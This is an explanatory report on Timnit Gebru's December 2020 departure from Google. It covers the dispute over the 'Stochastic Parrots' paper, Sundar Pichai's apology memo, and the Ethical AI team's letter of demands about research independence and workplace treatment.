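# The Google Ethical AI team's demands and Sundar Pichai's apology memo of December 2020

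## How Timnit Gebru left Google and what was in dispute

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the social harms of artificial intelligence. She worked at Google from September 2018 until 2 December 2020, where she and Margaret Mitchell co-led the Ethical AI team, a group of about a dozen researchers. Her job ended in a dispute with executives over a research paper. Google says she resigned, and Gebru says Google fired her. Thousands of employees and outside supporters protested. On 9 December, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to all staff to express regret at the effects of her exit and promise an inquiry. On 16 December, the Ethical AI team sent him a list of formal demands.

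### The people and the reporting chain

Gebru was known in the field before she joined Google. In February 2018, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published evidence that commercial software for detecting the gender of a face was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women, according to Simonite's WIRED article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021). She had also co-founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black researchers. She has since founded a research institute, and in 2026 she won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms and hype around AI, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026).

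Mitchell founded the team. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, she joined Google from Microsoft in 2016, and the next year two colleagues who wanted to make the company's AI products more ethical asked her to manage them. The team mostly did research, but it also tried to influence products. When members noticed that Gmail's suggested replies defaulted to "he" if a message mentioned an engineer, one of them raised this privately with someone on that project, and Google eventually removed gendered pronouns from the feature.

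Gebru and Mitchell reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran researcher whom they came to see as an ally. Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, was above Bengio. She reported to Jeff Dean, as Gebru noted in tweets reproduced in Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email*. Dean, the senior vice president in charge of Google's AI research, oversaw more than 3,000 people, and Pichai ran the company. Dean said that he and Kacholia made the decision about the paper. Bengio, the manager who worked most closely with Gebru, was "stunned" when he learned she was out.

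Relations along this chain were poor well before the paper. In late 2018 Gebru and Mitchell complained to Dean about a colleague whom others had accused of sexual harassment, and about women hired at lower levels than less qualified men. Google later dismissed the colleague. When he threatened to sue, company lawyers suggested that Gebru and another woman who had reported him hire their own lawyers. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some people avoided certain technical topics around her for fear of an argument about race and gender.

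### The paper

The paper concerned large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then produce fluent text. Google had a commercial stake in them because its own model, BERT, already helped run its search engine. In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of such models. Bender had not, so the two decided to collaborate and brought in Mitchell, three other members of Gebru's team and a graduate student.

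*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) surveyed known risks of large language models and reported no new experiments. The risks were the energy and money that training consumes, collections of text too large to check for bias, research effort drawn away from other approaches, and output that readers mistake for understanding. The paper recommended weighing these risks before building a model, and choosing and documenting its training text with care.

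An academic who saw the submitted version of the paper called it "middle of the road", and Mitchell had expected people to find it boring. Gebru had told Dean about the draft in October, and he replied that the subject was not his area but that he would learn from reading it.

### From the order to retract to the exit

On 7 October, Gebru submitted the paper for publication review, Google's internal approval of research before it goes to a journal or conference. Google approved it shortly after midnight on 8 October, according to The Verge's *Timnit Gebru’s team at Google is going public with their side* (2020), and the authors sent it to a conference on fairness in computing to be held the following March.

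About six weeks later, in the week before Thanksgiving, Kacholia scheduled a video meeting with Gebru at a couple of hours' notice. She told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of its five Google authors by 27 November, the day after the holiday. Gebru recalled Kacholia saying that product leaders and others inside the company had found the work unacceptable, but being vague about why.

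Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. Gebru's notes record complaints that the paper handled some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper raised. The document contained no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page answer asking how she might revise the paper instead of withdrawing it, and sent it to Kacholia on the day of the deadline. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia wrote back asking her to confirm that the paper would be withdrawn or the Google names removed from it.

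On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. One, to Kacholia, contained what became known as her conditions. She would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. If Google refused, she would leave after taking time to make sure her team could cope. Dean later described the first condition as a broader demand, for the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and their exact feedback.

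The other email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at Google Brain, the AI lab that included the Ethical AI team. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. Colleagues had been drafting a document about how few women the research organisation had hired that year (about 14 percent of new hires, by Gebru's figure, against 39 percent under Bengio). Gebru advised them to stop, because managers faced no consequences for missing diversity goals and gained nothing by meeting them. She described the handling of her paper, including the confidential document that was read to her but that she could not read herself, as an example of how the company silenced people like her. She suggested that they focus on holding leaders accountable and on outside pressure, for instance from Congress.

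Kacholia replied on the evening of 2 December, while Gebru was on holiday. She wrote that Google could not agree to the two conditions and that "we are accepting your resignation." She added that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", because parts of Gebru's email to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google had already shut off Gebru's work account, so the reply went to her personal address. Gebru first heard the news from someone she managed, who wrote to ask whether she had resigned.

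### Resignation or dismissal

Google has maintained that Gebru resigned. The morning after her departure, Dean told staff that "we accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." He reasoned that she had said she would leave unless the company met her conditions, and it would not meet them.

Gebru answers that she had proposed to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and that Google fired her before that discussion could happen. Her team coined the verb "resignate" for what Google did to her, as she explained to NPR later that month. Mitchell, who had received a copy of the email with the conditions, tweeted on 8 December that it "didn't even mention resignation". That does not quite contradict Dean, since a person can say that she will leave without using the word.

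The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. Gebru offered to leave if Google did not meet her conditions, but she set no date. Google rejected the conditions, chose the date itself, and cited her conduct as the reason for the hurry. By referring to ending things "faster", Kacholia conceded that Gebru had not offered to leave that day. Given this, "fired" seems the more natural word for what happened on 2 December, although Google can fairly say that Gebru raised leaving first.

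Vice reported that California law supported Gebru because it treats workers as fired if they give notice with a date and their employer then ends the job immediately. This is partly right, but the rule appears in guidance that the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) uses for a narrow purpose, deciding claims for unemployment benefits. People who quit without good cause cannot collect those benefits, so officials must determine which side was the "moving party" in the separation. The EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 5* sets out this test.

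Under California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, an employer who ends someone's employment before their announced leaving date has discharged them if they lose wages as a result. In one precedent, a woman gave notice on 24 October that she would quit on 15 November, but her employer let her work only until 31 October. The appeals board ruled that she had been discharged. In another, the employer sent a worker away five days early but paid her to the end of her notice, and the board ruled that she had quit.

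How the California rule applies to Gebru would depend on whether Google paid her beyond 2 December. The rule also assumes a leaving date, and she had not set one. The same guidance has a separate category, neither a quit nor a discharge, for cases in which each side reasonably but mistakenly believes that the other ended the job. The rule therefore somewhat supports Gebru's version, but it covers who may draw benefits and does not settle whether Google fired her in any wider sense.

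### Dean's defence and the team's rebuttal

Dean set out Google's case in an email to staff on 3 December, which he later made public. He complained that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although publication review requires two weeks. Someone had approved it, and the authors had submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. He also wrote that a cross-functional team had since found that the paper fell below Google's bar because it "ignored too much relevant research", such as recent work on making large models more energy-efficient and on reducing their bias.

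Researchers found the second complaint, about missing citations, odd. The paper had 128 references, and the draft MIT Technology Review described in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias but argued that these were not enough. Bender said she was open to adding more references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that publication review had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper. Even if Dean was right, the usual remedy is a revision, and Gebru had asked for the chance to make one. Simonite reports that Google said it told her so little because managers feared she would spread their feedback around the company.

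The Ethical AI team answered the procedural complaint on 7 December in an open letter on the Medium account of Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group behind the 2018 walkouts. Its members wrote that Gebru had not resigned, that there was "no hard requirement" of two weeks, and that Google applied its publication review "unevenly and discriminatorily". According to data they had collected, most past approvals came right before the deadline, and 41 percent came after it. The Verge's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai apologizes for Timnit Gebru controversy* (2020) confirmed that its reporters had seen the internal analysis, but did not give the number of papers or the period covered.

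If the figures are sound, Google waived the two-week rule for at least two papers in five, so the rule was not a good reason for singling out this paper. To support the charge of discrimination, the team would have to show that Google enforced the rule more strictly against some authors than others, which the overall percentages cannot do. The percentages also have no bearing on Dean's complaint about quality.

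### The petition

Google Walkout also ran a petition, separate from the team's letter. The signatories called Google's claim that Gebru had resigned false, and described the email to the mailing list as a "pretext" for firing her immediately, as quoted in ITPro's *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*. They wanted Dean and the others involved to meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they had rejected the paper. They also wanted a public account of events and a commitment from Google Research to academic freedom, according to Kahn (2020) in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. In these reports, they did not ask for Gebru's return.

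| Date in December 2020 | Google employees | Other supporters | Count reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (mid-morning, Pacific time) | nearly 600 | about 800 | Kahn |
| 4 | more than 1,400 | 1,900 | MIT Technology Review |
| 7 | more than 1,500 | not given | The Verge |
| 9 | more than 2,300 | 3,700 | The Verge |

The two counts for 4 December were probably taken at different hours. Pichai had replied by the time of the last count, a week after Gebru left.

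## Sundar Pichai's memo of 9 December 2020

Pichai replied in a six-paragraph email to everyone at Google on Wednesday 9 December. Axios broke the news that day. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the email was authentic and said the company had "nothing further to share", according to The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher* (2020). The email's exact wording matters because much of the argument that followed was about what Pichai had and had not apologised for.

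### What Pichai wrote

The Verge published the memo in full. Pichai began with the racial equity commitments that Google had announced earlier in the year. He wrote that he was proud of how employees had come together around them, but that the company still had a lot to learn. In his first mention of Gebru's exit, he said some of that learning would come from experiences "like the departure of Dr. Timnit Gebru".

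Pichai apologized in the second paragraph. He said he had heard the reaction to Gebru's departure, which had "seeded doubts" and left some employees unsure whether they belonged at the company. "I want to say how sorry I am for that," he wrote, where "that" can only refer to the doubts. He also accepted responsibility for "working to restore your trust", promising future work without admitting anything about the past.

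In the third paragraph he promised that Google would review the circumstances that led up to the departure and where it could have "led a more respectful process". It would look for every point where it could learn, "from de-escalation strategies to new processes". He said that he and Dean had spoken and were fully committed to this, and he praised Google's engineers for wanting to understand where things go wrong. This sounds like the post-mortem that engineers hold after an outage, in which they usually look for weak procedures and avoid blaming individuals. That works well for a server failure, but Gebru's supporters wanted to know who had made the decisions and why.

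In the line of the memo that critics quoted most, in the fourth paragraph, Pichai wrote that Google needed to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman leader of "immense talent" had "left Google unhappily". He said the loss had affected some of the company's least represented communities, whose members saw their own experiences in hers. He also called her an expert in an area of AI ethics where progress depends on "our ability to ask ourselves challenging questions", the closest he came to mentioning her research.

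He then told Black employees, women and other underrepresented staff that they belonged at Google, and that the burden of pushing the company to do better should not fall on them. He recalled that the equity commitments covered hiring, job levels, promotion, retention and leaders' accountability. In the last paragraph, he renewed those commitments for 2021 without adding any new targets or measures.

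### What he left out

Pichai referred to Gebru's exit as a "departure" three times and wrote "left" once, words that fit either a firing or a resignation. He called it neither, as CBS News pointed out in *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* (2020). His wording was a small retreat from Dean's flat statement to staff that she had resigned, but it conceded nothing to Gebru.

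Pichai apologised for the effect of Gebru's departure on other people, but not to Gebru herself. He praised her talent without saying that anyone at Google had treated her badly. He did not mention the disputed paper, the order to retract it, publication review, or Kacholia. These omissions matter because the protest was about research as well as race. The petition accused Google of "unprecedented research censorship", but Pichai answered almost entirely in terms of diversity and belonging and did not address the concern that executives could block an inconvenient paper.

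Pichai promised a review but set no deadline, did not say who would carry it out and did not commit to publishing the findings, although the petitioners had asked for a public account. On 17 December, nine members of Congress wrote to ask him about language models, corporate influence over research and diversity at Google. They also asked for details of the investigation, according to a news report that Bruce Hahne, a former Google employee, collected in alphabetworkers' *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru* (2020).

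The only other executive Pichai named was Dean, who had helped make the decision about the paper and had defended that decision in public five days earlier. Pichai wrote that Dean supported the review but did not say that Dean would run it, and he may have meant only that Dean would cooperate. Dean was a party to the dispute, however, and the memo did not say who in the review would be independent of him.

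### Who conducted the review

On 19 February 2021, the day Google declared the review finished, a spokesperson said that its legal team had worked with outside counsel, according to VentureBeat's *Google fires Ethical AI lead Margaret Mitchell* (2021). VentureBeat did not name the firm or say to whom it reported. Outside lawyers bring some independence, but these worked with the legal department of the company whose conduct they were examining. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that Google never disclosed what they found.

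Alex Hanna, a sociologist and senior research scientist in the Ethical AI team, said in CNN's *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry* that the company scheduled interviews with team members with little or no notice. "They were frankly interrogation sessions," she said, based on what Mitchell and others had told her. It is unclear whether these interviews were part of the review of Gebru's exit or a separate inquiry into Mitchell that began in January, so they are weak evidence about how Google ran the review.

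### Gebru's response

Gebru answered on Twitter within hours, writing that she saw "no plans for accountability" in the email and "further gaslighting". NPR's *Google CEO Apologizes, Vows To Restore Trust After Black Scientist's Ouster* quotes other posts in which she told Pichai not to paint her as an "angry Black woman" who required de-escalation strategies. She read his apology as regret for "how it played out" but not, so far, for what Google had done to her, which was an accurate reading of its wording.

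She explained the objection to "de-escalation" in an interview with VentureBeat the same day. As she described it, a company puts a Black woman in a bad workplace and ignores the emails and documents in which she complains. When she objects to being ignored, managers treat her anger as the problem and talk about how to contain her. De-escalation usually means calming someone who is losing control, so the word suggests that her temper was the problem and leaves out what she was complaining about.

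Pichai may not have meant this. He listed de-escalation among things Google could learn, and the managers had also escalated the dispute by ending Gebru's job during her holiday. But he did not say whose behaviour needed calming. Gebru understandably took the phrase as aimed at her, because Kacholia had cited her conduct as a reason for hurrying her out.

She had no faith in the review either. She thought Google was responding to the outcry because it had to say something, and that the promise was "a strategy to quell what is happening right now". She also doubted that Google could hold its leaders to account. They had risen without having to create a workplace where Black women could do well, she said, because they had no Black women under them, and they then decided whether other managers, such as Bengio, were doing a good job. She concluded that pressure had to come from outside, as she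 had told colleagues in her email to the mailing list.

This argument applies to the review whatever the motives behind it. Good intentions at the top do not help much if the people who would have to act on the findings are the people the review might criticise. Hahne took a similar view. He recalled Pichai telling staff, probably around the time of the 2018 reports of a $90 million payout to the executive Andy Rubin, that executives would need to hold each other more accountable. Hahne thought this could never work without outside enforcement.

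VentureBeat asked Gebru whether executives' pay should depend on diversity goals. She said it probably should, or that "something real" should depend on outcomes, because promises to do better next time had failed. However, she worried that white supremacist groups would attack such a policy as a handout to Black people. She wanted more time to think before proposing other policy changes. In February, Google tied some executives' pay partly to diversity goals.

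Gebru was less certain about the paper, saying it might have been the cause of her exit or an excuse for people who already wanted her gone. Either way, she objected that Google had tried to censor her work without discussing it and had done so disrespectfully. Pichai's phrase about a "more respectful process" addressed only the disrespect.

### Employees and other critics

Dean and Kacholia had also tried to calm staff the day before the email, at a meeting with the Black Googler Network. They spoke but took no questions, and a moderator handled the questions after they had left, according to Bloomberg's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai apologises for handling of departure of AI researcher*. Some employees called the meeting "tone deaf", and many talked about quitting. One Black woman wrote that the right thing was to acknowledge "that what happened to Timnit wasn't right", and that she had not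 seen any leader at Google Brain do so.

She wrote this before Pichai sent his email, but it is a fair standard for judging the email, which did not meet it. An employee who spoke anonymously to NPR made nearly the same complaint afterwards. Pichai had not apologised for the termination and still implied that Google had not fired Gebru, so the employee dismissed the email as "meaningless PR".

Researchers elsewhere disliked the phrasing too. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, wrote that Pichai had presented the firing as "something akin to a weather event", and that real people had done it and were hiding. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, called "left Google unhappily" a weird way to say "fired". Both posts appear in The Next Web's *Backlash intensifies* (2020).

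Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* reported that other critics said Google had promised to do better many times before. One precedent is from October 2018, when employees were about to walk out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Axios' *Google CEO* (2018) reported that Pichai wrote then that he was "deeply sorry for the past actions and the pain they have caused employees", and promised a "much harder line". He was apologising both for what people had done and for the pain it caused, while in 2020 he apologised only for the effect on employees.

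### Ozoma's comparison with Pinterest

Ifeoma Ozoma had a similar experience six months earlier. She had worked on public policy at Pinterest, the image-sharing company, and had complained that it underpaid her by its own pay chart. In June 2020, after she had left, she and another Black former employee, Aerica Shimizu Banks, publicly accused Pinterest of discrimination. The company at first said it was confident it had treated both women fairly. About a week later it apologised, according to WQCS's *Pinterest sounds a more contrite tone after Black former employees speak out* (2020).

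Ozoma told Axios that, apart from the names of the company and the women, Google's memo and Pinterest's were "the same almost word for word". She also objected that Axios and others had presented Pichai's email as an olive branch. She saw it as a PR effort that did further harm by misdescribing what had happened. Ozoma had ties to Gebru. The day before Pichai wrote, the two of them and Banks had jointly received the Bold Prize, a crowdfunded award for Black women leaders.

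Bloomberg's *Pinterest CEO Silbermann says parts of our culture are broken* printed the email from Pinterest's chief executive, Ben Silbermann, and it does resemble Pichai's memo. Both men wrote about Black employees' sense of belonging, acknowledged that these employees had carried the burden of educating the company, and apologised to current staff but not to the women who had left, whom Silbermann did not name.

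But Silbermann conceded much more. He called the state of the company's culture "a failure in leadership" and promised to add a person of colour to the board by the end of the year, include recruiting goals in his own performance review, and hire outside experts to examine pay. Pinterest's board then set up a committee of independent directors, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the company's workplace culture. The lawyer in charge reported directly to that committee, according to Pinterest's *Statement by the Board of Directors*. After five months the committee published recommendations, and the board adopted all of them, according to Pinterest's *Statement from the Special Committee of the Board*.

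"Almost word for word" is an exaggeration, and the differences mostly reflect poorly on Google. Pinterest was responding to complaints about its whole culture and Google to one employee's departure, which may explain part of the difference in scope. It does not explain why Google, with far greater resources, offered less independence and less disclosure.

### The case for the memo

Much of the first coverage was kinder. NPR reported in its headline that Pichai had apologised and vowed to restore trust, and Bloomberg reported an apology and an investigation. Engadget's *Google will investigate the controversial exit of a top AI ethicist* overstated the apology by saying it covered how Google handled the exit. Pichai apologised for the doubts that followed, and said Google would examine whether it could have handled the exit better.

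Even so, the email has a reasonable defence. Within a week, Pichai had stepped into a dispute that one of his top deputies was losing control of. He praised Gebru, whereas Dean had criticised her paper, and he ordered an inquiry that Dean had not offered. Announcing a review and its verdict in the same message would also have been odd. Google may have been wary of calling the exit a firing while Gebru could still sue, though Pichai gave no such reason.

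This defence explains why he did not settle the dispute over who ended the job. It explains less well why he did not apologise to Gebru, because some of the facts needed no review. Google had ended her job while she was on holiday and shut off her account before telling her. Pichai could have apologised for that without deciding anything else.

Few people seem to have defended the email publicly. Bradbury described its reception in the technology community as lukewarm in *Google CEO's apology for Timnit Gebru firing misses the mark*. Gebru had critics inside Google, but Simonite found that even people who thought her behavior unbecoming of a corporate researcher considered the company's response to her ham-handed.

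### Pichai's later remarks

Pichai returned to the subject on 28 January 2021, at an online session of the World Economic Forum. He said disputes over AI at Google looked intense partly because "we are a lot more transparent than most other companies". He took them as a sign that Google allowed debate, and added that "we need to get better as a company", according to Bloomberg's *Google CEO says internal rancor over AI due to transparency* (2021). By then nearly 2,700 employees had signed the petition, about 400 more than on the day of his email.

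The claim about transparency is hard to accept in this case. Dean had published his email, but much of what outsiders knew came from Gebru's posts, leaked messages and her team's open letter. Google had still not said who was conducting the review. Coulter reported that Pichai did not mention Gebru by name. Gebru replied the same day, "These people are unreal."

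## The Ethical AI team's letter of 16 December 2020

On Wednesday 16 December, a week after Pichai's memo, Alex Hanna of the Ethical AI team emailed him and other executives a link to a six-page letter, "The future of Ethical AI at Google", and said she was sending it on behalf of her team. The letter listed changes the researchers wanted in order to "rebuild trust", according to CNN's report, which CTV News carried as *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase*. CNN's source said the team had roughly a dozen people. Reuters could not determine how many of them had written the letter, according to Dastin and Dave (2020) in *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing*.

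The letter's full text is not public. Bloomberg reported on it first, and NPR, CNN and Reuters also saw copies, as did NBC News, according to Engadget. Each outlet quoted or paraphrased different parts. Together, their reports describe eleven demands, some about particular people and the rest about how Google treats its researchers and staff.

### Two weeks of private requests

On the night Gebru lost her job, members of her team joined a tearful video call that lasted until early the next morning, according to Simonite. They then rushed to meet any leader who would listen and asked for Gebru to return in a more senior role. They still thought they could get Google to fix things, and Mitchell wrote an apology script for Dean, as Bloomberg reported. Dean continued to defend the decision in public.

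A few days after Gebru's exit, Marian Croak, a Black vice president of engineering, moderated a meeting between Dean and Kacholia on one side and researchers and the Black Googler Network on the other, according to Grant and Bass (2021) in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*. This was probably the meeting of 8 December at which the two executives spoke but took no questions. Croak, who sat on an internal panel that reviewed sensitive technology, already knew of the disputed paper. Gebru had mentioned it to her that autumn, and Croak had said it sounded interesting and asked for a copy, but the dispute broke out before Gebru could send one.

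The team had already asked Google's leaders in person for Gebru's return. When that failed, they put the request in writing, and it became the letter's best-known demand.

### Kacholia, Gebru and Dean

The team wanted Kacholia out of its reporting chain. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," the researchers wrote, as quoted by Eidelson and Bergen (2020) in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*. They accused her of bypassing Bengio, their direct manager, to fire Gebru "without warning rather than engaging in dialogue", according to NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted*. This is consistent with Vice's report that Bengio had not known of any resignation. He did know about the fight over the paper, so the accusation concerns only the decision to end Gebru's job.

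In the sentence quoted in The Verge's *Google is restructuring its AI teams after Timnit Gebru’s firing*, the team asks only for Kacholia's removal from "our reporting chain". Google could have done that by having the team report to a different vice president, while Kacholia kept her job and the rest of her staff. Some reports overstated the demand by saying the team wanted her replaced or reassigned.

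The researchers also asked Google to offer Gebru her position back "at a higher level". They wrote that this would help re-establish trust and that her removal had demoralised the whole team. The published extracts contain no reason for the higher level, and Dean had already helped her get a promotion that spring. One possible reason is that Gebru thought Google had tried to hire her below the level her work justified. In her email to the mailing list, which Platformer printed, she wrote that "the only things that mean anything at Google are levels". A higher rank might have made it harder for a vice president to overrule her without discussing it with her.

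She probably would not have accepted. In an interview that NPR aired the day after the letter, she said Google had wanted "the idea of me being at Google but not the reality" (Allyn, 2020, *Google Employees Demand Company Rehire Black Scientist Who Spoke Up About Diversity*).

The team asked Dean and Kacholia to apologise to Gebru for how they had treated her, which Pichai had not done. It also wanted the executives involved in her firing held accountable. No report mentions a demand for Dean's removal, although he had taken part in the decision about the paper and Kacholia reported to him. The researchers may have thought he could still be persuaded, as Mitchell's script suggests, or that it was hopeless to ask Google to remove the head of a 3,000-person division.

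The researchers also demanded that management explain Gebru's dismissal and stop calling it a resignation, a word they described as "gaslighting" that had harmed Gebru and the Black community at Google. Pichai had avoided the word in his memo, so the complaint was mainly about Dean and the company's spokespeople. Dropping it would have meant giving up Google's position on the central disputed fact while the company's own review was still under way. The demand for an explanation was easier to reconcile with the review, since it amounted to asking Google to share its findings.

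### Research, complaints and retaliation

The team wanted to know how Google reviews staff papers, echoing the conditions Gebru had set and Kacholia had turned down. The researchers also asked for a public commitment, which Bloomberg described as one to academic integrity, CNN as one to the integrity of research at Google, and Reuters as one to greater academic freedom. A company can promise never to distort a finding and still decide which papers its staff may publish. The dispute over Gebru's paper was about that control over publication.

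The team also demanded an investigation into how Google handles complaints about working conditions, such as those Gebru had raised. According to Bloomberg, about a month after Gebru reported the colleague accused of sexual harassment, Dean put him in charge of a significant new research initiative. Dean fired him nine months later for what people familiar with the matter called "leadership issues". In 2019 Gebru, Mitchell and two others circulated a document saying that senior managers dismissed observations about inequality as "temper tantrums". Google says that many of the accounts are inaccurate and that it began investigating the colleague as soon as it received reports about him.

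In the letter, the researchers called for racial literacy training for management, arguing that "the toxicity" towards people of colour in Google's research organisation "needs to stop". Google reported that Black people made up 3.7 percent of its workforce in 2020. The researchers wrote that without more concrete and immediate action, leaders' promises on diversity were "virtue signaling".

The team's demand for manager training was slightly at odds with what Gebru had told colleagues two weeks earlier, that education and discussion achieved nothing while managers faced no consequences. The team at least aimed the training at managers, where she thought the problem lay, but a course gives them no new reason to act differently.

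Finally, the researchers asked Google not to punish anyone who had supported Gebru. They wrote that the company often harmed and marginalised workers "without outright firing them". William Fitzgerald, who worked in communications at Google for a decade, similarly told NPR that people who kept challenging those in power there "will get squashed or pushed out". Organisers of a 2018 employee walkout say that Google fired them, and a federal labour agency had recently accused the company of illegally firing employees who tried to unionise, according to Allyn.

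### The argument about independence

Most of these demands share one argument, that the researchers' work "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas" and also to examine AI that Google's competitors deploy. Otherwise, the researchers wrote, both the work and "the legitimacy of the field as a whole" were at risk.

Suppose a Google researcher publishes a paper that finds a Google product to be fair. The paper is good evidence only if Google would also have let the researcher publish the opposite result. Once readers suspect that managers hold back bad results, they have to trust the good ones less, along with the team's criticism of rivals, which starts to look like marketing. Simonite notes that independent experts already treated company-paid research on pollution this way, while AI ethics still relied heavily on corporate researchers.

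A company can lose this credibility without blocking many papers. Bender told NPR that researchers at Google would now be wondering when somebody might order a retraction. If they drop awkward projects at the start, nobody outside Google will hear about those projects.

Mitchell had made a version of this argument to executives before Gebru left, telling them that publishing the paper would support the claim that Google could police itself. At least one outsider later reacted as the team had predicted in its letter. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, had applied for a Google grant in December 2020 because he considered the team a "strong example" of what corporate researchers could do, but he later turned down the $60,000 in protest.

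In alphabetworkers, Hahne interpreted the line about revenue as a demand for the right to block unethical business, and compared it to earlier staff campaigns against work for the Pentagon and the border patrol. He seems to read too much into the line. The subject of the sentence is research, and researchers can contest a product by criticising it in public while leaving executives free to sell it. The team was asking for less than a veto, which makes the demand easier to defend.

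### How Google's position compares

Google declined Allyn's request for an interview and pointed to emails in which executives said they vigorously supported free thinking and independent research. Its stated objection was to the quality of one paper. In a public statement on 4 December, Dean said that the paper raised valid points but had gaps that "prevented us from being comfortable putting Google affiliation on it", as O'Brien of the Associated Press reported. On this account, Google would publish criticism of its own technology if the criticism were good enough.

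The choice that Kacholia gave Gebru counts against this. The paper could go ahead if the Google authors took their names off it, which would have protected Google's name without fixing any of the gaps. A company may reasonably not want its name on work it considers weak, but it may also want to keep its name off findings that embarrass its product teams. Google would not tell Gebru who had objected or let her see the objections in writing. The demand for transparency mattered so much because, without it, nobody outside the decision could tell whether Google was applying a quality standard or a commercial one.

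Google's record in other cases was mixed. With the team's help, it had given up potential revenue by limiting its face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose. Dean also pointed out that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors.

Other work met more resistance. In spring 2020, Gebru wanted to use a public dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, to test whether software detects pedestrians equally well whatever their skin tone. Google's lawyers asked the team to speak to Waymo first, and months of meetings followed before the work started. Waymo said it wanted the conclusions to be reliable. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained in a long internal email that company lawyers had changed a paper on language models,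 which was published after Gebru left. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in" and said the lawyers had played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's technology.

A week after the team's letter, The Verge (2020) reported on a "sensitive topics" review that went beyond the usual check for trade secrets. Employees who wanted to evaluate Google's own services for bias had to consult the legal, PR and policy teams first. This requirement is hard to reconcile with a review concerned only with quality, since PR staff are not experts in judging whether a paper cites enough research.

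These cases suggest that Google found it easier to accept advice from its ethicists, even expensive advice, than published findings about its own products. Gebru valued publication for this reason. She told Bloomberg that when the team could not influence Google from inside, it sometimes published a paper, and the outside attention led to internal changes. Executives who understood this had a motive to control what the team published, which the team had reason to resist.

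Gebru's previous employer, Microsoft, had handled a similar conflict differently. She was working there when she and Buolamwini published their study of face-analysis software, which found serious errors in Microsoft's own service. She faced only questions from a product manager, and her lab then promoted a New York Times article about the study on its homepage. Microsoft may have had less at stake than Google did with language models, but the case shows that a large company can tolerate what the team was asking for.

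### The letter from Congress

Nine Democratic members of Congress also sent Pichai a letter that day with questions about Google's AI research. Hahne dated it to 17 December, but Dastin and Dave reported it on the 16th. Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden led the group, which included Senators Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker. The group asked for Google's current policy on reviewing research, which overlapped with the team's demand, and for a concrete plan to address each problem they raised.

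Clarke sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that would have required large companies to evaluate certain algorithms. Hahne therefore saw the letter as a trap for Google, which would either strengthen the case for such a law by ignoring the letter or accept Congress's authority to supervise it by answering. Hahne probably overrated the pressure, because a letter from individual members of Congress does not oblige a company to reply.

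Google did not publicly reply to the team either. It did not respond to NPR's request for comment and did not immediately respond to Reuters or CNN.

### The 2018 walkout as a precedent

Google employees had sent their leaders a list of demands before. On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 of them walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Gebru, two months into her job, was among them. A year later, *The Google walkout* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) compared the organisers' demands with what Google had done.

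| Demand in 2018 | Google's response after a year |
| --- | --- |
| No forced arbitration for anyone, including contractors, and the right to bring a colleague to HR meetings | Arbitration optional for full-time employees; colleagues may attend, but each only twice a year |
| An end to unequal pay and opportunity, with pay data open to all staff | Earlier diversity goals restated, with a promise to consider diverse candidates for most senior roles; no response on pay data |
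| A public report on sexual harassment | An internal report, and a promise of yearly aggregate figures on what staff get fired for |
| A clear, anonymous way to report misconduct, and an independent HR department | A promise to look into the reporting process, and a dedicated team for harassment complaints |
| A chief diversity officer who answers to the chief executive, and an employee on the board | No change to the officer's role; no response on the board seat |

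Forced arbitration means that workers must take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google first dropped the rule for sexual harassment cases, then for discrimination cases in February 2019, as Meyer (2019) reported in *Google Will No Longer Force Workers to Arbitrate in Discrimination Cases*. Continued pressure could therefore change Google's policies, but Eidelson and Bergen judged in December 2020 that most of the walkout's demands remained unmet.

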